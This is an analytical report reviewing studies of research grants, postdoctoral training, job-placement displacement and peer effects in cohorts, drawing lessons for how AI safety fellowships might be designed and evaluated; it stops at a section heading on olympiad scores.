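Applicants who didn't get the grant kept working, which may be why the return looks so terrible. If one paper is a 7% increase, they must have published about 14 papers each. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that many of them found another funder. If so, the study, like the College Possible trial, compares the grant with whatever applicants found instead, and doesn't show what would happen if the NIH stopped giving grants. Counting papers would also miss any improvement in their quality.

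### More money after a narrow win

The *Matthew effect* is sociologists' term for the tendency of early success to bring more success. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) looked for it among applicants for the Veni, a €250,000 grant for recent PhDs in the Netherlands. The Dutch research council scores the proposals and funds everyone above a strict cutoff. Bol and colleagues compared applicants ranked one or two places above the cutoff with those ranked one or two places below.

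| Outcome | Narrow losers | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the council's mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received more than twice as much in later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000 excluding the Veni grant itself. Later funding did not differ significantly between other neighbouring ranks, which makes it hard to attribute the jump to better proposals. There was no similar jump in publications or citations, so near the cutoff the grant seems to have affected who got money and professorships without measurably affecting the research.

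Part of the gap arose because fewer losers applied for the mid-career grant, although most of those who didn't apply had not left academia or the country. Among applicants, 44% of narrow winners (26/59) and 25% of narrow losers (10/40) won it. If losers had applied as often as winners, with the same 25% success rate, about 15% of all narrow losers would have won the grant instead of 10%, closing 5 of the 16 points between the two groups. If the additional applicants had done as well as the winners, the gap would have closed by 8 points. Much of the rest may be because reviewers favour people who already have a grant, or because the first grant gave winners time to write a better proposal.

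Little of this is a gain for Dutch science as a whole, because the council's budget is limited.

Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that those who barely missed don't conclude that they have no chance. A safety fellowship could do this by adding one sentence to its rejection email.

### Do near misses come back stronger?

In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) seem to have found almost the opposite. They studied scientists who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years and whose R01 applications, submitted between 1990 and 2005, scored close to the funding line. Of these, 561 won funding and 623 did not. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 recorded characteristics, including earlier publications and citations.

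The near misses were more likely to give up. A year later, the share of them still active at the NIH was about 11 percentage points lower than among the narrow winners. But the near misses who remained did better work, as measured by citations. Over the next five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers. Wang and colleagues conclude that failure itself probably taught people something or made them try harder.

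The near misses who stayed may have done better on average because the weaker ones left. Wang and colleagues tried to allow for this by removing the narrow winners with the fewest highly cited papers until the same share remained in each group, and the near misses were still ahead. This check works if losing only drives people away. But the study counts people as active only if they later apply for or receive an NIH grant, so it may miss good winners who have five years of money and don't need to apply again, while equally good scientists who lost have to.

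Suppose there are 100 narrow winners and 100 narrow losers. Each group has 50 strong scientists, 20% of whose papers become highly cited, and 50 weaker scientists, 8% of whose papers do. All of them write the same number of papers, and losing doesn't affect anyone's work.

| | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong scientists who apply again | 30 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Weaker scientists who apply again | 30 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
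| Highly cited papers among those who apply again | 14% | 17% |

A researcher who studied only the people who reapplied would conclude that failure had improved them. Removing 12 weaker winners, which leaves 48 people in each group, raises the winners' rate only to 15.5%.

A recent preprint, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, suggests that something like this happened. It uses 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and Canada. Among people close to the funding line who applied again five years later, those initially turned down had papers that attracted more citations. But the difference disappeared when the researchers included people who never applied again, and also when they looked ten years ahead. One of the preprint's referees thought that a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund, accounted for the whole pattern.

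The same data support the Dutch result, but with a much smaller effect. Close to the funding line, 20% of winners and 18% of losers later got another grant from the same funder, a gap that could be chance. The researchers' statistical model, which uses all the applications, gives stronger evidence that winners apply again more often. It estimates that an average applicant has a 36% chance of reapplying within five years after winning and 29% after losing. The researchers found no sign that reviewers consistently gave earlier winners higher scores. Most of these funders don't use a strict cutoff, so the comparison is less reliable than the Dutch one, and it misses anyone who moved to a different funder.

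A safety fellowship should therefore track everyone who applied, including those who seem to have left the field. Comparing fellows only with rejected applicants who still work in AI safety could make rejection appear to help people's careers, because it omits the rejected applicants who left.

### America's graduate fellowship and a British award

The National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship funds three years of a doctorate and was worth $138,000 in 2021. The foundation publishes the names of winners and runners-up, who receive an "honorable mention", but not the scores that a cutoff study would need. *Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021) instead compares 3,678 winners and runners-up from 1995 to 2005, matched on field, type of university, sex, earlier publications and other characteristics.

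Winning raised the chance of completing the doctorate by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, from about 85%. It raised the chance of getting a postdoctoral post by 5.7 points but had no clear effect on getting a tenure-track job. Winners also published more and were more likely to write papers with their supervisors, which is some evidence against the concern that students with their own funding miss out on an apprenticeship.

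Even these modest effects may be overestimates, because Graddy-Reed and colleagues left out runners-up who won the fellowship in a later year, which removed some of the most promising people from the comparison group. But the runners-up also had an honour to put on their résumés, so the comparison misses part of the value of recognition.

Other evidence on the fellowship is only descriptive. Over 16 years, winners in the sample received about 238 citations on average and runners-up about 160, but that raw gap partly reflects differences in ability. In a survey of winners, runners-up and supervisors about their experience, 63% mentioned benefits and 7% drawbacks. One runner-up was glad to have lost, because raising money elsewhere had made them independent.

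*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) compares winners and losers among 814 applicants who reached the final stage for early-career awards from Britain's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016. After weighting for age, past funding, citations and other characteristics, the researchers found that winners later secured more research income but did not publish more or receive more citations. The estimated difference in income is probably too high, because they excluded 45 losers who had won a similar award from another funder. Viney works for UK Research and Innovation, the council's parent body.

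They also report that winning increased citations for women but not for men. The difference between the two effects is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. By contrast, earlier work by Graddy-Reed and colleagues on the American fellowship found more publications for men and no evidence of an effect for women.

### Why some awards change more than others

What rejected applicants do next explains much of the variation in how grants affect careers. A grant can't change a career much if the people who miss it still get most of the money. In Wang and colleagues' data, an R01 is worth about $1.3 million over five years, yet over that period the near misses received only $0.29 million less from the NIH than the narrow winners. Many must have applied again and won.

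Losing can harm a career more where later funding depends on earlier awards. Applicants who narrowly won the Dutch grant went on to get more funding and more professorships than those who narrowly lost, although their papers were not cited more. This is roughly what we would expect if the award served mainly as a credential.

Doctors in the NIH programme spent two years doing laboratory research when they would otherwise have seen patients, and they did so before they had settled into a career. Most winners of an R01 or a Veni grant, however, were already doing research and would have continued without the grant, at least in the short term.

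A safety fellowship can resemble any of these, depending on whom it admits. For a doctoral student who already works on AI safety, it is much like a small, prestigious research grant. Without the fellowship, that student would probably find another mentor or apply again, so the main benefits are likely to be an earlier start and a stronger résumé. A software engineer or physicist who has never done safety research is more like the doctors in Bethesda, because without the fellowship they may stay in the same job for years.

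Even for the engineer, the 17-point effect on research jobs is a generous estimate of what a fellowship would do. The doctors' program lasted two years, almost nine times as long as a twelve-week fellowship, and rejected doctors faced the draft, so they could not reapply every six months. Organizers who want a similar effect should look for capable people who would otherwise be doing something else, and keep the successful ones for longer than twelve weeks.

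## Are postdoctoral posts a bridge to a research career or a holding pattern?

A postdoctoral post is a temporary research job for someone who has finished a PhD. Postdocs, the people who hold these posts, work under an established scientist, usually in a university laboratory, and are meant to learn to develop their own ideas, win grants and eventually run a laboratory. In biomedicine a post typically lasts two or three years, and people often take several in a row. A postdoctoral post is nearly compulsory there for anyone who wants a tenure-track job, the usual route to a permanent position at an American university. But most biomedical postdocs don't get a tenure-track job, and on average they earn less for years than people who went straight from a PhD into other work.

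### How a queue forms

Professors have good reasons to hire postdocs whether or not those postdocs will find permanent jobs. A postdoc is a highly trained researcher who works long hours for modest pay, and the university promises nothing after the contract ends. The National Academies' *The Postdoctoral Experience Revisited* (2014) describes dramatic growth in the number of American postdocs paid from research grants or non-federal money. A professor may train dozens of postdocs over a career but leaves only one vacancy on retirement.

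Suppose 100 people start postdocs every year, and universities fill 30 permanent posts a year from among all the postdocs. Each year a fifth of the postdocs also give up and find other work, as the PhDs who joined Insight did. The number of postdocs, P, settles where as many people leave as arrive:

100 = 30 + 0.2P, so P = 350

The average person spends 350/100 = 3.5 years as a postdoc, and 30% eventually get a permanent post.

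| | Entrants per year | Permanent openings per year | People waiting | Average stay | Get a permanent post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 30 | 350 | 3.5 years | 30% |
| Entrants double | 200 | 30 | 850 | 4.25 years | 15% |
| Openings double too | 200 | 60 | 700 | 3.5 years | 30% |
| Starting point, but 35% give up each year | 100 | 30 | 200 | 2 years | 30% |

When the number of entrants doubles, each one's chance of a permanent post halves, but the pool of postdocs grows slowly, from 350 to 450 in the first year and to about 690 after five years. People who enter early in an expansion may therefore have little idea how large the pool will become.

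Much like the case in the last row, a time limit would save people years of waiting but would not create any permanent posts. In 2000, the National Academies recommended a total limit of about five years. An NIH working group has since recommended a five-year cap, according to *Washington Update*, the newsletter of FASEB, a federation of American biology societies.

### What biomedical postdocs gain and lose

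The National Academies' review criticized most funders and research institutions for not tracking what became of their postdocs. In *The impact of postdoctoral training on early careers in biomedicine*, Kahn and Ginther (2017) used national surveys to follow 10,402 people who earned American PhDs between 1980 and 2010. About 80% of them started their careers in a postdoc. Their time as postdocs averaged 4.5 years and, contrary to common belief, showed no long-term increase. The number of postdocs grew mainly because there were more PhDs. The surveys leave out postdocs who earned their PhDs abroad, so the competition was stiffer than these figures suggest.

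Ten years after the PhD, 27% of employed former postdocs had a tenured or tenure-track research job and 35% worked in industry. For people who graduated between 2001 and 2003, the tenured or tenure-track share was 21%. Between 1981 and 2013, the number of tenure-track jobs in biomedicine grew by about 8,700 (150%), while the supply of American PhDs grew by 102,000 (278%).

Part of the problem was that Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, then slowed the increases. The share of biomedical PhDs who held a tenure-track job ten years after graduating fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2005, and stayed there until the data end in 2013. Meanwhile, the number of new PhDs kept rising until 2008. Training programmes take several years to respond to a boom, so their largest cohorts can graduate after hiring has slowed.

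People who started in a postdoc earned a median salary of $44,724 in their first four years, compared with $73,662 for those who went straight into work (both in 2013 dollars). After adjusting for field, background and signs of academic ability, Kahn and Ginther found that the postdoc group's salaries were still about $12,000 lower after ten years. Over fifteen years, former postdocs in industry earned about $240,000 (21%) less in total than colleagues who had skipped the postdoc.

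These people did not enter postdocs at random. Postdocs tended to come from better-ranked departments and to have finished their PhDs faster, so Kahn and Ginther think the true loss may be even larger than their estimate. However, the 20% who skipped a postdoc may have had unusually good job offers, or been better at the things companies pay for. In that case, the average postdoc would not have earned as much as they did by skipping the postdoc.

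Diethorn and Marschke (2023), in *Task Mismatch and Salary Penalties*, used the same surveys and also found that former postdocs in industry earned less, by 16% a year. They point out that three-quarters of postdocs mainly do basic research, but only 10% of former postdocs in industry do. In non-tenure-track academic research, where the work is more like a postdoc, former postdocs earned 16% more than others. Kahn and Ginther had found that former postdocs earned less there too. The results differ because Kahn and Ginther grouped people by the job they held ten years after the PhD, while Diethorn and Marschke used the job people held in each year. Using each year's job seems better because many people moved in and out of these posts.

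This pattern suggests that postdocs learn something, but that much of it is useful only in a job that many never get. In the University of Kansas' *Study recommends changes to postdoctoral science positions* (2017), Ginther says that most would be better off taking a job straight after the PhD. She is probably right about their income, but ten years on, 72% of former postdocs were doing research, compared with 45% of those who had skipped the postdoc, and some people will gladly accept less money to do research.

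### Awards designed as bridges

Some awards are designed to lead from a postdoc to a permanent job. The best known is the NIH's K99/R00, which pays for one or two years of supervised research (the K99) and then up to three years in the winner's own laboratory (the R00). The second part begins only when the winner has a faculty job, normally on the tenure track. Because winners bring their own funding, they are cheaper and less risky for a university to hire.

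That rule also makes some success rates meaningless. Suppose 100 people win a K99 and 80 of them find a faculty job and move on to the R00. The placement rate among R00 holders is then 100% by definition. Even the 80% rate among all winners would be weak evidence of the award's effect. Suppose 65 of the 100 would have found a faculty job without the award, and 20% of ordinary postdocs find one. Then 45 points of the 60-point gap between winners and ordinary postdocs come from selection and 15 from the award.

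The real split could easily look like this, because reviewers look for the same papers and research plans that university hiring committees want. Even a well-designed comparison may find only a modest effect. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) estimates that the NIH's ordinary postdoctoral fellowships, which lack the second stage, raise the chance of a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points.

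Independent junior fellowships go further by letting a few new PhDs skip the postdoc and run a small research group of their own, as the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts does. Selection probably accounts for even more of these fellows' success, since an institute will trust a laboratory only to someone whose doctorate was exceptional. But the fellowship also changes the person's working life more than another grant would. Someone who starts a group at 28 instead of 33 gains five years of independence, even if they would have become a professor anyway.

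Among ordinary postdocs too, those on their own fellowships have higher salaries, better mentoring and more control over their research than those who work on a supervisor's grant, according to the National Academies. Again, some of this difference probably reflects who wins fellowships, because strong applicants can also choose good supervisors.

FASEB reports that the NIH working group wants to expand and revise the K99/R00. A bigger programme would help its new winners, but it would help postdocs as a group only if universities created additional posts for people who bring their own funding, rather than offering them existing posts that would otherwise go to someone else.

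### When one person's job is another's rejection

Diethorn and Marschke estimate that doing a postdoc raises a person's chance of a tenure-track research job by 21 percentage points. Even if that is exactly right for each person, much of the gain is an advantage over other applicants and doesn't add to the number of professors. If every biomedical PhD skipped the postdoc, universities would still fill their faculty jobs, just with younger people.

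An ordinary randomised trial can make such displacement look like success, as in the hypothetical case of a coin toss between two applicants. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues designed an experiment in France to measure displacement, reported in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012).

The French labour ministry hired private agencies to help young graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. A caseworker was supposed to meet each graduate weekly, look for suitable vacancies and keep in touch during the first six months of a new job. The agencies earned up to €2,100 per person. They were paid a quarter of that when someone enrolled, 40% when that person found a job lasting more than six months, and the rest if the person was still employed six months later.

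The experiment used two random draws. The first determined whether 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers in each of 235 local areas would be offered help, and the second determined who in each area received the offer. This let the researchers compare people who missed out on an offer with similar people in areas where nobody received one.

The table covers people who had no job at the start. It shows differences in the share who had a permanent job or a fixed-term contract of at least six months when researchers surveyed them eight months later.

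| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Offered help, compared with people in the same areas who were not | +2.5 points |
| Not offered help, compared with people in areas without the programme | −2.1 points |
| Offered help, compared with people in areas without the programme | +0.4 points |

Most of the difference in the first row arose because the people who missed out did worse than they would have done without the programme. The remaining 0.4 points is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so an evaluator who looked only at the first row would have mistakenly reported a small success. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports in its summary *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France* that even the first-row gap had gone after twelve months.

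The size of the displacement is uncertain. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level, and the estimated loss for fixed-term contracts alone, 1.3 points, could be due to chance. We would also expect people who missed out to do worse where more of their rivals got help, and Crépon and colleagues found no such pattern. But eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so even raising coverage from 25% to 75% of them changed the share of all young job seekers offered help by less than ten points. The displacement appeared among men but not women, and the researchers had no solid explanation for this.

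Displacement was worst where jobs were scarce. J-PAL reports that in the most competitive markets, people who missed out on the programme were 7.7 percentage points less likely to be employed than people in areas without it. This makes sense if employers there had a fixed number of vacancies. Where firms can easily hire more people, helping one applicant doesn't necessarily hurt another. Crépon and colleagues cite an evaluation of a British programme for unemployed young people that found no significant harm to others.

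A newer Swedish experiment, also randomised at two levels, makes it less likely that the French result was a fluke. *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?* (Cheung, Egebark and colleagues, 2025) found that help with job searches reduced unemployment among those who received it but displaced other jobseekers. The help worked mostly because caseworkers referred people to vacancies, so they applied sooner for the most relevant jobs. Mentors in safety fellowships do something similar when they tell fellows about openings.

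### Is there a queue in AI safety?

People who study hiring in AI safety expect 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish research programmes in 2026. MATS has reported that between 75% and 80% of its alumni work in the field. At those rates, the 2026 fellows would need about 1,500 to 2,000 posts. There seems to be no public count of openings. One organisation received 670 applications for a single role, but this is weaker evidence of a shortage of posts than it seems, because each person can apply for many jobs. If 1,000 people each apply for 50 of the same 100 jobs, every job attracts an average of 500 applications, although there are only ten people for each job.

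The count of fellows is also higher than the number of people, because some people take more than one fellowship. People often advise newcomers to start with an unpaid, part-time programme and then apply for a paid one.

A second fellowship may be what someone needs, particularly if the first lasted only a few weeks, but it can also be a holding pattern, as a second postdoc can. Suppose 100 people finish a fellowship, 30 get jobs in AI safety and 50 join another fellowship in the field. The first programme can report that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety, and a second programme with similar results can report the same. Both rates would stay high while the number of people without a lasting job grew.

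Experienced researchers who can supervise others seem much scarcer than beginners. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Their answers suggest that organisations are so short of experienced staff that they insist on recruits who can contribute without much supervision. If the field gained 50 new research managers a year and each could supervise four juniors, it would have room for 200 more juniors a year, whether fellowships produced 500 or 2,500.

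AI systems now do some of the coding and routine experiments that organisations used to give to junior researchers. This may further reduce demand for beginners, although those who direct such systems well could become more useful.

Safety researchers are better placed than biomedical postdocs to create research jobs. A postdoc can do little to create another professorship, but a safety fellow who becomes a good manager makes room for several juniors, and one who founds an organisation, as Marius Hobbhahn did, makes room for more. The current surplus of juniors could therefore supply mentors later, provided that enough of them stay for the years it takes to gain experience, and repeated three-month fellowships are a poor way to keep them.

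### Jobs that nobody fills

Many employers would say there is no surplus. Safety organisations leave posts open for months despite hundreds of applications, and they compete hard for the few people they consider ready. Some fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. A fellow who fills a post that would otherwise have stayed empty does not displace anyone.

Employers can struggle to fill jobs even when many people apply, if most applicants fall below the standard employers set. Whether a fellowship can help depends on why they fall short. Some hiring managers have seen people with impressive résumés do badly at the actual work, and a fellowship might fix that. Another sees at least 20 apparently qualified people in every round. Organisations like that one may be holding out for a perfect candidate, or may have nobody to supervise a merely good one, and more graduates won't help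 with either problem.

The answer greatly affects a fellowship's value. The hypothetical fellowship that spends $5 million on 100 people and causes ten additional placements spends $500,000 per placement. If employers would have filled six of those ten posts with equally good people anyway, the field gains only four researchers, at $1.25 million each. If they would have filled only one, it gains nine, at about $556,000 each. The displaced people may do useful work elsewhere, so these costs are somewhat too high.

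Displacement is probably lowest in the jobs that employers find hardest to fill, such as research managers, heads of operations, security specialists and people who understand both the technology and government. Most research fellowships train junior researchers, who already have the most programmes. An experienced research manager recruited from another field would be less likely than a junior researcher to take a post from someone else, and could supervise some of the people already waiting for research posts.

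## What do the other members of a cohort contribute?

Fellows in the same cohort can find mistakes in each other's plans, share what they know about employers and keep each other going when a project stalls, though they may later compete for the same jobs. Experiments with students and startup founders show that peers affect how a person performs. The effect can be good or bad depending on who mixes with whom, and economists who designed groups to help weaker students seem to have harmed them instead.

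### The Meyerhoff Scholars Program

The Meyerhoff Scholars Program at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) is a well-known programme built around its cohort. It began in 1988 to get more Black men into science, admitted women after the first year, and has been open to students of all backgrounds since 1996. According to UMBC (2025), about 1,780 people apply each year, the top 200 to 250 attend a selection weekend with their parents, and roughly 90 get an offer. The Baltimore Banner reports that the programme recently celebrated its 500th alumnus to earn a doctorate.

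Scholars start with a six-week "summer bridge" before their first term, where they take intensive science and maths training and get to know each other. First-year scholars live together on campus, and staff expect them to work in study groups. Placements in laboratories give them research experience, which is all that many other undergraduate programmes offer. Staff advise them on courses and personal problems, monitor their progress and help them apply to graduate school. A scholarship covers much of the cost. Staff also expect a lot of scholars, and tell them from the start that the goal is a research doctorate. They would rather scholars took a PhD than went to medical school.

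### Students who turned the offer down

*Outcomes and Processes in the Meyerhoff Scholars Program* follows Black students who received offers from the program between 1989 and 2004. Of the 479 who joined, 28.6% (about 137) completed a STEM PhD, compared with 6.0% (about 15) of the 249 who declined and went to other universities. The gap is much too large to be chance.

After adjusting for school grades, test scores, sex and year of entry, the paper finds that joining multiplied the odds of earning a PhD by 7.5. It wrongly describes this as making scholars 7.5 times as likely to earn one. Before adjustment, the share of scholars who earned a PhD was 4.8 times the share in the comparison group.

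Both groups had passed the same selection, and the 28.6% includes scholars who later dropped out. The students who declined had slightly better school grades and test scores than those who joined, so the programme didn't simply get the stronger students. Programme slides published by the National Academies describe the comparison group as students who pursued STEM majors elsewhere, which suggests they had not lost interest in science.

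But the two groups may have had different plans. Someone undecided between research and medicine has good reason to turn down a programme that pushes people towards a PhD.

Suppose 24% of students who are already set on research at 18 finish a STEM PhD wherever they study, and 3% of other students do. If one in seven of those who declined was set on research, 6% of all those who declined would finish a PhD, as in the real data. If half the scholars were set on research, 13.5% of all scholars would finish one even if the programme had no effect. Motivation would then explain a third of the gap between the two groups.

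The comparison also mixes the effect of the programme with the effect of studying at UMBC. Some of the students who declined may have gone to more famous universities, where first-year science courses cause more students to leave science. The programme probably turns a good number of students into scientists, but its true effect is likely smaller than a factor of 4.8.

People close to the programme have done much of the research on it. Its co-founder Freeman Hrabowski, for example, co-wrote *African American College Students Excelling in the Sciences* (Maton, Hrabowski and Schmitt, 2000). In 2021 the What Works Clearinghouse rated this study as meeting its standards "with reservations", the best rating it gives to a matched comparison.

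### Penn State and North Carolina

From 2013, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute supported copies of the programme at two large, predominantly white research universities to find out whether the original depended on an unusual founder or a particular campus. *Designing for Change*, a study of the project, explains that the Millennium Scholars at Pennsylvania State University and the Chancellor's Science Scholars at the University of North Carolina were supposed to reproduce every part of the original.

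UMBC reported "notable success" at both universities after four years. This is encouraging, but UMBC was reporting on copies of its own programme. Four years is also only long enough for the first students to finish a bachelor's degree, so the report can't show whether the copies produce as many PhDs as the original.

Even a perfect replication would not show which part of the programme works, because every scholar gets all of it. If the scholarship alone produced the whole effect, a university that copied everything would get the same result as one that copied only the scholarship, but would spend much more. The parts also overlap. *Looking at Myself in the Future*, a study of the North Carolina programme, describes students who find mentors among programme advisers, laboratory staff, other students and friends, so the effects of mentoring are hard to separate from those of the cohort.

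*Outcomes and Processes in the Meyerhoff Scholars Program* examines the role of the cohort specifically, using questionnaires from 109 later scholars. Those who felt a stronger sense of community after the summer bridge found the programme more useful a year later, and were more likely to think of themselves as scientists by the end of their second year. But a generally enthusiastic student would give high scores on all three questionnaires, and all 109 had a cohort, so there was no one without one to compare them with. A better test is to give everyone the same programme and vary only who is in their cohort.

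### Squadrons designed to help weaker students

The US Air Force Academy divides its first-year students into squadrons of about 30. Members of a squadron live in neighbouring rooms, eat and study together, and have little contact with other first-years. The academy assigns them more or less at random, so *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?* (Carrell, Sacerdote and West, 2013) uses several years of records to measure how squadron members affected each other's grades. Students in the bottom third of predicted grades did better in squadrons where more people had high verbal scores on the SAT, a college entrance test. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of high scorers raised these students' average grade by about 0.05 on a four-point scale.

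The academy then let the researchers use this finding. Of about 2,700 students who entered in 2007 and 2008, half went into randomly assigned squadrons as usual. A computer program sorted the other half to give every weak student as many classmates with high verbal scores as possible. As a result, some squadrons had mostly weak and strong students, and others had mostly students in the middle.

| Predicted grades | Expected effect on average grade | Actual effect (standard error) |
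|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | +0.053 | −0.061 (0.031) |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 (0.039) |
| Top third | +0.003 | −0.012 (0.036) |

The students the design was meant to help got slightly lower grades. The effect was less than a tenth of a standard deviation and is significant only at the 10% level. There is stronger evidence that these students didn't get the expected gain, because the difference between the expected and actual effects is about 2.4 times its standard error.

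Carrell and colleagues think the students sorted themselves by ability. They later asked the students whom they had studied and spent time with. In the designed squadrons, the share of weak students' study partners who were also weak was 17 percentage points higher than in the random squadrons. Most of that rise, 12.5 points, would have happened even if students had picked partners at random, because the program had also put more weak students together. The rest came from their choices. The pattern is clearer in friendships. Random choice would have raised the share of weak students' friends with high verbal scores by 11 points, but that share hardly rose.

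Only about a quarter of the students gave usable answers to the survey, and they were recalling their first year at least a year later. Records of who chose to share a room are consistent with their answers. Carrell and colleagues can't rule out a related explanation, that weak students learn best with middling students around. Someone who has just understood a problem may be easier to ask for help than someone who never found it difficult.

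The researchers could not have predicted this from the earlier data. A few squadrons had many weak and many strong students by chance, and the weak students in them had done no worse than usual. A fellowship with a few dozen alumni would have much less evidence for designing an ideal group.

### Classmates who had already started a company

Harvard Business School puts its students into sections of 80 to 95 people who take all their first-year classes together. A computer program assigns them partly at random and partly to balance characteristics such as sex, nationality and previous industry. It doesn't balance the number who have founded a company, so some sections have none and others have ten or more. *With a Little Help from My (Random) Friends* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2013) uses this variation to study how former founders affect classmates who have never started a company. It covers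 5,897 students who graduated between 1997 and 2004, and its main results are based on the 60 sections with the most complete records.

Adding two or three former founders (one standard deviation) to a section cut the share of its other students who started a company around graduation from about 3.9% to 2.9%. The whole decline was in companies that later failed. Lerner and Malmendier found no significant effect on the number of successful companies, which they defined as those that by 2011 had gone public, sold for more than $5 million, or reached 50 employees or $5 million in annual revenue.

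Only 26 founders in the data met this standard, so the study could easily have missed a modest rise or fall in their number, especially a fall, since there were so few to begin with. The researchers therefore also looked at the share of new companies that failed, which was lower in sections with more former founders. This result was statistically significant in most versions of the test. The former founders therefore probably discouraged bad ideas more than good ones, but the study can't rule out that they discouraged some good ones. The data on who started a company also came from a survey at graduation, so some of the people who seemed to give up may only have postponed starting one.

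The former founders didn't seem to put their classmates off business in general, since those classmates took just as many courses on entrepreneurship. Whether the founders' own companies had succeeded made no clear difference. Lerner and Malmendier suspect that the founders helped by criticising particular plans, but nobody recorded the conversations.

This explanation also fits the finding that founding rates varied less among sections with more former founders. Suppose each former founder has a 30% chance of noticing the fatal flaw in a classmate's plan. A section with one former founder would catch 30% of bad plans, and a section with four would catch 76% if they judged independently. In a section with only one or two, whether anybody notices depends largely on luck.

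### Founders who advised each other

*When Does Advice Impact Startup Performance?* (Chatterji, Delecourt and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment at a three-day retreat for Indian software startups in January 2016. The researchers paired 100 founders at random. For two days, the partners advised each other on managing people and growing their companies, and each founder left with a checklist of changes to make.

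Before the retreat, the founders had reported how often they set goals, measured their employees' performance, gave feedback and explained what they expected from a project. The researchers combined the answers into a score, on which one standard deviation is roughly the difference between doing these things monthly and weekly. A founder whose partner scored one standard deviation higher had a company about 28% larger after the retreat, and the chance that it was still operating two years later rose from 75% to 85%. The published version, also called *When does advice impact startup performance?*, reports the same two figures.

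These effects are large for two days of conversation, and they overlap because a company that closed counts as having no employees. Closures could account for much of the 28%. The founders had also chosen to come to a retreat for advice, and may have been unusually willing to act on it. Some partners probably stayed in touch afterwards. The effect was about twice as large when both lived in the same city, but there were only ten such pairs.

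The experiment shows that the choice of partner matters, but it can't show that advice from other founders is better than none, because every founder had a partner. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that founders copied bad habits as readily as good ones, because people are poor judges of their own management. Founders with a business degree hardly responded to their partners. The same seems true of those who had been through an accelerator or incubator, who may already have had mentors to ask, but the evidence for them is weaker.

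### Offices, housing and the mix of people

Fellows who share an office or house can learn from each other, but the Air Force students had neighbouring rooms and still kept to people like themselves. The Indian founders, by contrast, had a partner, a list of topics and a checklist to finish. Neither study compared organised meetings with unplanned ones, but it seems unwise to rely on a shared space alone when it would take an hour to have each fellow criticise another's research plan in the second week.

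Rearranging people among groups improves the total only if some people benefit more than others from an experienced colleague, or if the first experienced person in a group adds more than the fourth. If an experienced researcher helps every office equally, moving that person from one office to another helps the second as much as it hurts the first.

The second condition holds in the invented example of former founders who each catch 30% of bad plans. If there were four offices of equal size and four former founders, placing one in each office would catch 30% of bad plans overall. Placing all four in one office would catch 76% there and none elsewhere, or 19% overall. This is a reason to spread experienced fellows across offices, provided that they talk to the others.

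The Air Force result is a reason not to build a group from beginners and experts with nobody in between. An office that mixes ten people new to machine learning with former students of two professors could easily split in two. In a large group, fellows can also more easily find people like themselves and avoid everyone else. Working in pairs prevents this, but each fellow then depends heavily on one person, who may give bad advice. Changing partners every few weeks would limit the damage from a poor match.

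Harvard's former founders were giving advice about something they had tried themselves. AI safety fellows often have strong opinions about which research is useless, but few have a record that would show whether they are right. A colleague's objection, like a mentor's, is therefore a poor reason to drop a project unless it points to a specific test that failed.

### Evaluating people who influence each other

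A programme's effect on one person is harder to define when it depends on who else is there. An admission lottery for the last 20 places in a cohort of 60 estimates the effect of a place in that cohort. If the fellowship later doubles in size and admits people with less experience, a place may benefit a fellow less, even with the same mentors and stipend.

Influence within a cohort also makes the results less certain than the number of fellows suggests. If one office happens to have an excellent group, all 20 people in it may do well together. Statisticians allow for this with a simple formula, where n is the number of people, m is the size of each group and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between groups:

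effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 60 fellows in three offices of 20 and a within-office correlation of ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is 60 / 2.9, or about 21. Chatterji and colleagues similarly allowed for correlation between the two founders in each pair.

Fellows can also influence rejected applicants, many of whom live in the same cities, go to the same events and read the same drafts. If fellows teach them something useful, the two groups end up more alike, and comparing them understates what the fellowship achieved.

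Similar outcomes among friends don't prove that they influenced each other. Three fellows from one office may join the same organisation because one persuaded the others, because they had the same mentor, or because they became friends through an interest they already shared. The three experiments avoided this problem by measuring people's characteristics before they met and assigning them to groups largely at random. A fellowship could do the same with housemates or review partners. A single cohort of 120 fellows would have 60 random pairs, more than the Indian trial had.

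## How much talent do selective programmes never see?

Lottery and cutoff studies compare people who applied to a programme, so they leave out anyone who never applied. Suppose a fellowship takes 120 of its 2,200 applicants, and another 2,200 equally able people have never heard of it or assume they couldn't afford to go. Even a perfect follow-up of every applicant would give the same results whether or not those other people existed. Entrepreneurs First justifies backing people early partly by pointing to founders whom other investors never meet, but it can't count the founders it misses either. Counting the people a programme misses requires a measure of ability that covers both applicants and non-applicants.

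### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

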